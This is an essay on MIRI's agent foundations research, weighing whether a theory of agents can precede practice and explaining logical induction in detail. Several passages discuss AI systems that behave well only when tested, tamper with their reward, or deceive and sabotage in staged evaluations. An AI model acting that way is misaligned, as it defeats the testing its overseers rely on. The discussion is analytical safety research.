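Soares used Pearl's work again in the comments on the essay for MIRI. A commenter, jacob_cannell, had argued that AI resembles computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations that are too complex to analyse formally, so they judge them by experiment. Soares answered that the designers of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same. Those systems reasoned from databases of facts using many improvised rules, until Pearl and others replaced a whole class of improvised solutions with a better theory. Soares thought other tools as important as this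 one were still missing.

This is a good example of theory improving engineering, but Pearl had working expert systems whose failures he could study. jacob_cannell also replied that Pearl's Bayesian networks had replaced the old systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Robotics, computer vision and speech recognition kept their improvised systems for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

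Later events supported jacob_cannell's view of how AI would advance. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, and developers have improved them mainly by experiment. Another participant in the same discussion had written that nobody sincerely believed superintelligent AI built from deep neural networks was imminent, a remark that a reader in 2025 called "deeply ironic". Developers use probability constantly, since they train a language model to give a high probability to the words that actually come next, but this requires only finitely many possibilities at each step. None of this refutes Soares's claim about reliability, because developers still cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do.

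### Does generality make a question answerable?

In his essay for MIRI, Soares says that Kolmogorov asked how one would ideally handle empirical uncertainty. He compares this to asking how one would ideally handle logical uncertainty, or build a model of the world at several levels of detail.

Kolmogorov's question was narrower than MIRI's, because his axioms leave the starting probabilities to the user. A theory of ideal reasoning must also specify which probabilities to start from and how to act on them. AIXI specifies both, so Hutter's work is a closer precedent for MIRI's questions than Kolmogorov's. Soares acknowledges that nobody builds practical systems by running AIXI, but he values such theories for the concepts they supply.

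A general question can also be badly posed. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on the essay for MIRI, suspected that the puzzle about diamonds and smaller particles arises only because AIXI assumes a single true model of the world. A system with limited computing power would keep several models and switch between them, using the detailed ones only when the added precision justified the extra computation. It could always keep its everyday concept of carbon. Designers would still have to make the models match, but Sotala expected ordinary machine-learning research to solve that problem, because any generally intelligent system would need it solved.

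Pascal and Fermat could settle their question by counting the cases another way, but Soares and Sotala had no example to check, because no system of the kind they were discussing existed.

### The consolidation objection

Kolmogorov could check his axioms against many accepted answers, such as the odds for two dice. Agent foundations has no comparable set of answers for the systems it is ultimately about, because nobody has a mature practice of building highly capable AI that reliably does what its designers intend. A theorist can prove theorems about a definition of such a system but have no way to tell whether the definition is right.

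Researchers want a definition of a corrigible AI, roughly one that lets people correct it. In a comment on Altair's 2025 post about agent foundations, Donald Hobson observed that an empty command window for the programming language Python already seems to qualify, since it does whatever one tells it. Most people feel that something is missing, but Hobson found it hard to say what separates a corrigible AI from a convenient feature of a programming language. That feeling is some evidence against a definition that includes the Python window, but it is much weaker than the evidence a wrong answer about dice would provide against a theory of probability.

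The objection does not show that agent theory must fail. The theory of quantum computing succeeded before any quantum computers existed, but its theorists could rely on the tested rules of quantum mechanics. Agent foundations needs similarly testable assumptions, and its defenders have suggested several places to find them.

### Experience of agents

Altair believes that decades of living among people, and intensive discussion with other researchers, already provide the information a theory of agents needs, and that the remaining work is to understand it. Altair argues that a theory of matter needs experiments because everyday observation is compatible with many different laws of physics, whereas agency, like computation, does not depend on the material in which it occurs. Altair reports never feeling the need to run an experiment for this research.

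The longest criticism came from a commenter now listed only as "anonymous", who replied that researchers need experiments to distinguish a useful mathematical model from the many similar ones that fail. They can study people, the only generally intelligent beings available, and can easily question AI models that already behave somewhat like agents. If a theory applies to neither, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first dangerous systems. The commenter quoted Soares's own prediction that early artificial minds will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no goal that anyone could separate from the rest.

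The same commenter thought that we still need to know how far the AI models we want to control are agents. People seem to act as agents in only some respects. For example, someone who saves carefully for a pension may also eat a whole packet of biscuits after deciding not to. A theory of agents would have to identify which parts of a system's behaviour it describes, and thinking about ideal agents does not seem to be enough for that.

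Other participants defended theory. One of them, aysja, listed successes such as Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. Aysja answered the complaint that we hear only about the abstract ideas that worked by saying that most experiments are forgotten too, and that the successes may be valuable enough to justify the failures. The anonymous critic replied that experiments are meant to discard failed ideas, and that a theory never tested against observations can survive indefinitely without being any good.

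Altair then qualified the original position, saying that doing no experiments did not mean having no contact with reality. Altair worried constantly about whether the assumptions matched reality. After more than three years of work, there was still no theory with strong claims to test, and there might not be one for a few more years. This answers the charge that the research ignores reality, but it also means that by 2025 it had produced no results that others could compare with their experience of agents. That comparison was supposed to take the place of an established practice.

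Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which critics fault for studying energies that experiments cannot reach. In Showell's view, researchers in agent foundations similarly reason about ideal superintelligent systems and make no testable predictions about real ones. Altair disagreed, saying that most researchers in the field do not work that way and that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

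Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction inside AIXI, weighs every program that could have produced the data so far. Cole Wyeth had predicted that language models, without special training for the task, would do reasonably well at predicting data drawn from this mixture of programs, and he reported that they apparently do. He called the connection very loose, but the example shows that a theory of ideal reasoning can have consequences for existing models that researchers can check.

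Altair also used Turing as a precedent and said that Turing had wanted to build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted this, and dsj pointed out that Turing was solving Hilbert's decision problem. Altair accepted that the claim was uncertain. Mateusz Bagiński was persuaded that armchair work might be enough, but asked whether a theory of agents would resemble the theory of computation at all. It might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers often find a surprising regularity before they can explain it. Kleiber's law, for example, was measured before anyone explained it. It states that an animal's energy use grows as its weight to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the law from the branching networks that carry resources through a body.

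Bagiński's comparison is the fairest summary of the disagreement. If agency is like computation, a few good definitions may be enough. If it is like biology, theorists will probably need to look for regularities to know what to explain.

### Results from decision theory and reinforcement learning

A second reply to the consolidation objection is that theorists of agents do have accepted results. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The total value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and anyone who calculates a different total has made a mistake. The program should therefore prefer this to a single immediate reward of 8, but not to one of 12.

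Decision theory also has arguments that certain preferences are self-defeating. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one coin for each exchange. Starting with A, this person pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and now has A again but three fewer coins. Such results limit what a theory of rational agents can permit, although the anonymous critic of Altair's post asked how much they prove about real agents' behavior.

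Some of the questions that MIRI considered most important have no agreed answer. One is Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains 1,000,000 coins if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take an open box of 1,000 coins as well. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive 990,000 coins on average, and people who take both receive 11,000. But the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking both always yields 1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice since 1969. The problem matters for AI because people or other programs may be able to predict what a program will do by running a copy of it.

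Standard reinforcement learning is also limited by its assumption that the reward arrives from outside the program. In the real world, a program might be able to tamper with whatever calculates its reward. Any new theory should reproduce the standard results when tampering is impossible. This is a real constraint, as the classical rules were for Kolmogorov, but many theories could satisfy it and still disagree about programs that can tamper. Similarly, the ordinary results for a fair coin were compatible with any value for the probability that the share of heads converges. Mathematicians settled that value by adopting countable additivity, which they already trusted from the study of length. Theorists of agents have not agreed on a principle that would settle the cases where tampering is possible.

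### Is waiting too dangerous?

Even if theory works better after a practice has developed, waiting for that practice may be unsafe. The essay for MIRI describes an experiment, reported in 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary computer search to design an oscillating electronic circuit. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of oscillating by itself. A simulation without radio waves would not have revealed this possibility. Soares concluded that extensive testing is essential but not sufficient for superhuman AI.

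In the comments on that essay, jacob_cannell suggested testing populations of childlike AI systems in a simulated world, without telling them they were being tested, and keeping the safest designs. A commenter called Manfred gave two reasons why this might fail. As a system becomes more capable, it gains new ways to act, so a system that behaves well with few options may not do so with many. A system that depends on its makers also has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what they are.

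Manfred added that evidence from repeated trials does not accumulate well, because the trials are not independent. The number of tests matters much less than whether they can detect the problem. Suppose a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be pretending, behaving well only under test. If a pretender always recognises a test, both kinds of system pass every time, and after a million passes the probability that the system is pretending is still one half. Suppose instead that each test has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching a pretender. A pretender then has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance of passing 20 tests, so after 20 passes the probability that the system is pretending falls to about 11 per cent.

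This is a good argument for understanding a system before giving it much power, but it does not make theory without practice more likely to succeed. Altair suggests that theory can succeed without practice, because nuclear physicists got the first reactions mostly right at the first attempt, and cosmologists learned about the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it. Cosmologists, however, had many observations. Enrico Fermi's group built and measured about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite, none of which could sustain a chain reaction, before building the one in Chicago that did so in December 1942. They succeeded at the first attempt because they had found quantities they could measure safely beforehand. Agent foundations would be in a much stronger position if it could identify such quantities for AI.

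### An assessment from 2017

In 2017 a grantmaker who led a large philanthropic funder's work on technical AI safety tried to estimate the benefit of research that aims to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. The grantmaker accepted that basic science has often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted, and that theories such as AIXI are unsatisfactory.

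The grantmaker's main doubt was whether the theory could be applied. It had not found a case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. Two accomplished researchers had called AIXI a source of inspiration, but MIRI hoped for a greater benefit than that. The grantmaker gave the theory about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping to build safe advanced AI if the theory matured and other safety research made little progress. It lowered the estimate to about 10 per cent after considering the alternatives, the most promising of which was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

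Soares answered that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must handle logical as well as empirical uncertainty. He expected a good model of logical uncertainty to be useful in the way Bayesian reasoning is in machine learning. He also argued that AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas researchers were already using. That explanation is plausible, but it also describes a consolidation that changed little in practice.

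These percentages are one person's judgement, and the grantmaker expected parts of the assessment to turn out wrong. The prediction about methods has held up so far, since developers now rely heavily on training models from human demonstrations and feedback. Their success with current models does not settle whether the method will work for much more capable ones.

### Alignment practice in 2026

The practice of trying to make AI models behave as intended hardly existed when Soares wrote, but it does now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe parts of it in the reports they publish with new models. The companies train models on people's judgements of their answers and on written principles. They also place models in staged situations where the models could deceive or sabotage a task, read the reasoning the models write down, and look for signs of particular concepts in the models' internal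 activity.

Some of this work has clear tests. Two evaluators can agree on whether a model deleted a file it was told to keep, and a developer can count how often this happens before and after a change in training. These results could constrain a theory. For example, a proposed definition of deception should classify the plain cases as the people who study them do.

Developers have no accepted test of whether a model as a whole is aligned. They test in different situations and set different thresholds, and, as Manfred warned in 2015, a good result in a staged situation may not carry over to a real one. A developer can count minor failures after releasing a model, much as an insurer counts deaths, but cannot safely learn about catastrophic failures this way. By the definition used for probability, alignment is a practice for many particular behaviours, but not yet for the most important question,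 whether the model as a whole is aligned.

The consolidation objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2015, and it also suggests a different way of working. A theorist can now proceed in much the same order as Kolmogorov did with probability: try to put the methods for detecting deception or sabotage on a common basis, check the result against recorded cases, and only then extend it to systems that do not exist.

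### What became of the programme

MIRI, which used Kolmogorov as a precedent for its own work, no longer leads this research. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year. MIRI's change of priorities does not show that the mathematics was worthless.

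Others have continued this work. Altair works at Dovetail, a small group that seeks to understand AI agents mathematically, and includes the work of Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Richard Ngo, John Wentworth and Alexander Turner in the field. Altair also says that the field is not yet cohesive and that much of the existing work is hard to understand. Ngo had earlier doubted that intelligence would have a theory as simple as those of physics. In a comment on the same post, he said he had changed his mind dramatically and now thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics.

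The most developed answer to any of the questions Soares named in 2015 was logical induction, a theory of logical uncertainty that MIRI published in 2016.

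## Logical induction compared with the 1933 axioms

A person can be unsure what a computer program will output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because they know the input but have not worked out what the program does with it. Bayes's theorem deals with uncertainty about the coin toss, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a theory of uncertainty about unfinished calculations.

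### Why the axioms leave no room for doubt about a theorem

Let A be the statement that 1 + 1 = 2, and let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so it holds in every logically possible outcome in which A holds. By Kolmogorov's axioms, an event that contains another is at least as probable, so P(A) ≤ P(B). Anyone who is certain of A must then be certain of B, even without having calculated the digit. The same applies to every theorem, however long its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues note that I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

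People have sensible uncertain beliefs about mathematical facts they have not computed. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most of us would give a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of a digit of π that is too far out to compute. Similarly, before testing a large number N for divisors, a mathematician might give it a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a 100-digit number.

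The axioms allow us to treat the unknown digit as the throw of a ten-sided die, but nine of the ten outcomes would then contradict arithmetic. The axioms do not determine which other contradictions to allow or how to revise the probabilities as the calculation proceeds. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 proposed requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. This rule does not determine what probability B should have before the proof.

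### A weaker betting test

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the rules of probability with an argument about bets. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a claim is true, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20 and pay out $1 either way. This guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and only people whose probabilities obey the rules are safe from it.

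For mathematical claims this test is too strict. A bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can sell a worthless ticket on it to anyone who has not. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that only someone who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs could avoid all such losses. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore kept the bets but limited the bookmakers' computing power. Their theory has three components:

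- A deductive process is a growing list of proved statements. On day n it might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence each day. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.
- A trader is a program that buys and sells shares in response to the prices. It must work out its strategy for day n in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices.

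To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits those already proved and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within a fixed limit under all these labellings while its possible gains grow without limit. A market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have been down is $4.50. By day 1,000 it has gained $500, and its gains keep growing, so this market is not a logical inductor.

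*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this approach with a simpler market in which shares pay only when a proof appears. In that market, a price would measure the chance of a proof, and a sentence and its negation could both be worthless. Under the 2016 rules, a trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. For example, suppose it is provable that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved separately. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and together they are worth at least $10.

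The logical induction criterion has the same form as Jean Ville's betting test for random sequences, except that the gamblers bet on mathematical statements and must compute their strategies quickly.

### Pricing a digit of π

Suppose that each day a market opens for shares in a new sentence of the form "this digit of π is a 7". The digits are so far along in π that the deductive process reaches each one only long after its market opens. If one tenth of these digits are 7s, a share should cost about 10 cents.

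If the market keeps charging 15 cents, a trader can sell one share, wait until someone has computed the digit, and then sell a share in a new sentence. After 1,000 settled shares, the trader has taken in $150 and paid out about $100. Its profit grows without limit, and it never risks more than $1 at a time because it has only one unsettled share. If the market keeps charging 5 cents, a trader can profit by buying instead. The opening prices of a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents.

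This argument assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out digits of π that are 7s more or less often than one time in ten. Von Mises required almost the same of his collectives, but with different limits on the rules. When Yuan wrote, nobody had even proved that all ten digits occur equally often in π in the long run.

If a quick partial calculation could tell whether each digit was odd, the price of a 7 would have to approach 20 cents for odd digits and zero for even ones. The prices of the ten sentences about a single position also constrain one another. If they add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each and later pay out exactly $1, whatever the digit is. Once the deductive process has reached the digit, the price of each sentence moves towards $0 or $1.

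### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces one:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit.
2. Run each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down its orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
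3. Combine all of these into one trading firm, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 1/2^(k + b). Trader k joins on day k.
4. On day n, choose prices at which the firm's new trades can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

The firm's total gain can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. The weights ensure that its members together can never lose more than $2. If any one trader could make unlimited gains, so could the firm, which step 4 prevents. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

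In step 4, the prices depend on the firm's orders and the orders depend on the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem resolves this circularity. Consider a rule that raises the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. For example, if it orders 3 − 10p shares of a sentence at price p, the price is 30 cents and the order is zero. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to such a set.

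Continuity also makes it possible to price sentences that refer to their own price, such as "my price on day n is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, the trader would want to trade at every price. With continuous orders, there is a price at which the trader doesn't want to trade, and for a sequence of such sentences the prices approach 50 cents.

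### What the theorems establish

Earlier writers had proposed many properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 of them and show that their algorithm has 12. They designed it only to be computable and to resist exploitation by efficient traders, and the other ten properties follow from those two.

One theorem connects logical induction to Kolmogorov's axioms by showing that, with unlimited time, its prices come to obey the ordinary rules of probability. The price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. In the limit, theorems have price 1, contradictions have price 0, and the prices of mutually exclusive sentences add. A result that Haim Gaifman published in 1964 then implies that the limiting prices define a probability measure on the set of all consistent ways of labelling sentences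 true or false.

Abram Demski had already described a computable method with consistent limits in 2012. The main advance of "Logical Induction" in 2016 was to show that prices can become accurate long before a proof is available. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on input n proves it for that input, but may take far more than n days. The price on day n of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still approaches $1 as n grows. "Logical Induction" compares this to the way G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

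Other theorems concern a logical inductor's prices for statements about its own prices. Today's price of a sentence approaches today's estimate of its later price. Roughly, the probability the inductor assigns to a sentence, on the assumption that its price will later exceed 95 cents, is at least 95 per cent in the limit.

In the discussion below Yuan's post, mathematicians asked how much of their own reasoning the theory covers. David Corfield thought one of the field's most interesting questions was what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture, and he stressed the role of analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's authors, replied that if a polynomial-time program can detect a correlation between two lists of statements, a logical inductor will use it. Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be put in that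 form.

### What the theory does not provide

The algorithm is far too slow to use. "Logical Induction" calls the running time "abysmal" and says logical inductors are not intended for practical use. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, by looking for related statements that might help settle it.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for accurate prices. Suppose we had a computable rule that gave, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If the sentence has no proof, its price converges to something below $1, so it will eventually be lower than the rule allows for a theorem. But Turing and Church showed in 1936 that no method can decide provability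 in general, so the rule cannot exist.

The criterion also places no requirement on the prices of any particular day. A logical inductor remains one if we set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and leave all other days unchanged.

"Logical Induction" also gives no guarantee that a logical inductor will answer sensibly when asked what would follow if a theorem were false. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. The theorem was proved in 1994, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from the negation of a proved theorem. Such questions matter for decision-making because a program choosing among actions has to reason about what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.

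### How much is consolidation

Like the 1933 book, *Logical Induction* brings together ideas from many sources. The betting argument comes from Ramsey and de Finetti, and Hacking and Eells had already called for a weaker version of it. Scott Aaronson had argued in 2013 that theories of logical uncertainty must account for computing limits. The weighted combination of all possible programs resembles Solomonoff induction, the prediction method in AIXI. Research on prediction markets had already treated prices as beliefs. The paper also uses Brouwer's theorem, which was about a century old.

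Logical induction had much weaker agreed results to build on than the numerical answers Kolmogorov inherited. Most of the 17 properties describe how a good reasoner should behave, and some of them conflict. For instance, no computable method can have consistent limits and also become certain of every general statement once it has seen enough true examples. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the second property. For any length one can compute, a logical inductor for arithmetic becomes confident that no contradiction has a proof shorter than that, but its price for "arithmetic is consistent" never converges to $1. "Logical Induction" acknowledges that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution.

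Still, a theory of logical uncertainty can be checked against more than most theories in agent foundations can. Anyone can compare the 1/ln N estimate with the actual number of primes in a range. Corfield gave an example of how a mathematician might revise a belief. Suppose you are 50 per cent sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and then learn that it gives the right area for a flat ring, which is the case where the height is zero. If you had given a 10 per cent chance to the formula being wrong but passing this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. A small practice of making such calculations existed before 2016. Logical induction has theorems about similar patterns, but its algorithm is too slow to supply the probabilities.

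Logical induction contains more substantial new mathematics than Kolmogorov's six axioms. A pair of dice is enough to show that the axioms can be satisfied, but proving that a logical inductor exists took the full trading-firm construction. That proof is closer to Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which also establishes that an object with certain properties exists.

### Observation and users

Mathematical proof clearly connects logical induction to the facts, because computing a digit of π settles every bet on that digit. Kolmogorov needed Cournot's principle about very small probabilities to connect his numbers to observation.

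But Kolmogorov's theory also limits how far a frequency is likely to stray from its probability in a fixed number of independent trials, so a larger gap is good evidence against the model. The logical induction criterion has no such bound. Changing a program's probabilities on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the criterion, so no finite record of those probabilities could show a violation. This is the most serious difference for anyone who wants assurance about a particular AI system.

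Many people already used probability by 1933, but logical induction has mainly interested theorists. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. The 2016 paper *Logical Induction* suggested that economists and game theorists could use logical inductors in place of idealised people who know every consequence of their beliefs. It also proposed an experiment in which researchers would choose a narrow subject and a collection of very simple traders, find approximate prices with standard optimisation methods, and check whether those prices respect logical patterns. The paper said this remained to be tested.

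### Its purpose, and reviewers' doubts about MIRI's research

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed logical uncertainty among the problems to solve before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. They argued that we could ask a capable AI system to find better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning, because we know what it should approximate. Without probability theory, the task would have been much harder to specify. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* lists logical induction under research on highly reliable agents and says that, for safety, an equation defining general intelligence is preferable to "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge".

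Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers would find it easier to build reliable systems if they could relate their shortcuts to an algorithm known to behave well in principle. They cited Solomonoff's theory as a precedent. It cannot be computed, but its basic approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in machine learning. This similarity does not show that the theory gave rise to the practice. Soares, one of Garrabrant's colleagues on the paper, later said that AIXI, which builds on Solomonoff's theory, combined ideas that researchers were already using.

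Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016) contains assessments of a related 2015 result by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They wanted a program to be able to check a proof that its replacement is safe. Gödel's theorem limits this, because a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a way for a program to approve a chain of successors of any chosen finite length, using stronger assumptions about infinite sets for longer chains.

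The external reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that the method had not been tried on an actual self-updating program. Two internal reviewers doubted that the problem would matter for real AI. They expected advanced systems to use rules of thumb or learned methods instead of proving theorems, and one thought that the reliability of such systems would be an empirical question.

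Logical induction answers part of this criticism, because it concerns systems that reason with probabilities. One internal reviewer had suggested that such systems could avoid the difficulty about self-trust by judging their own reliability from evidence, as people do. The theorems about a logical inductor's future prices support that suggestion. The doubt about learned methods remains. Even if someone showed that a neural network approximates a logical inductor, they would still need a limit on the size of its errors after a realistic amount of computation, which the 2016 theorems do not provide.
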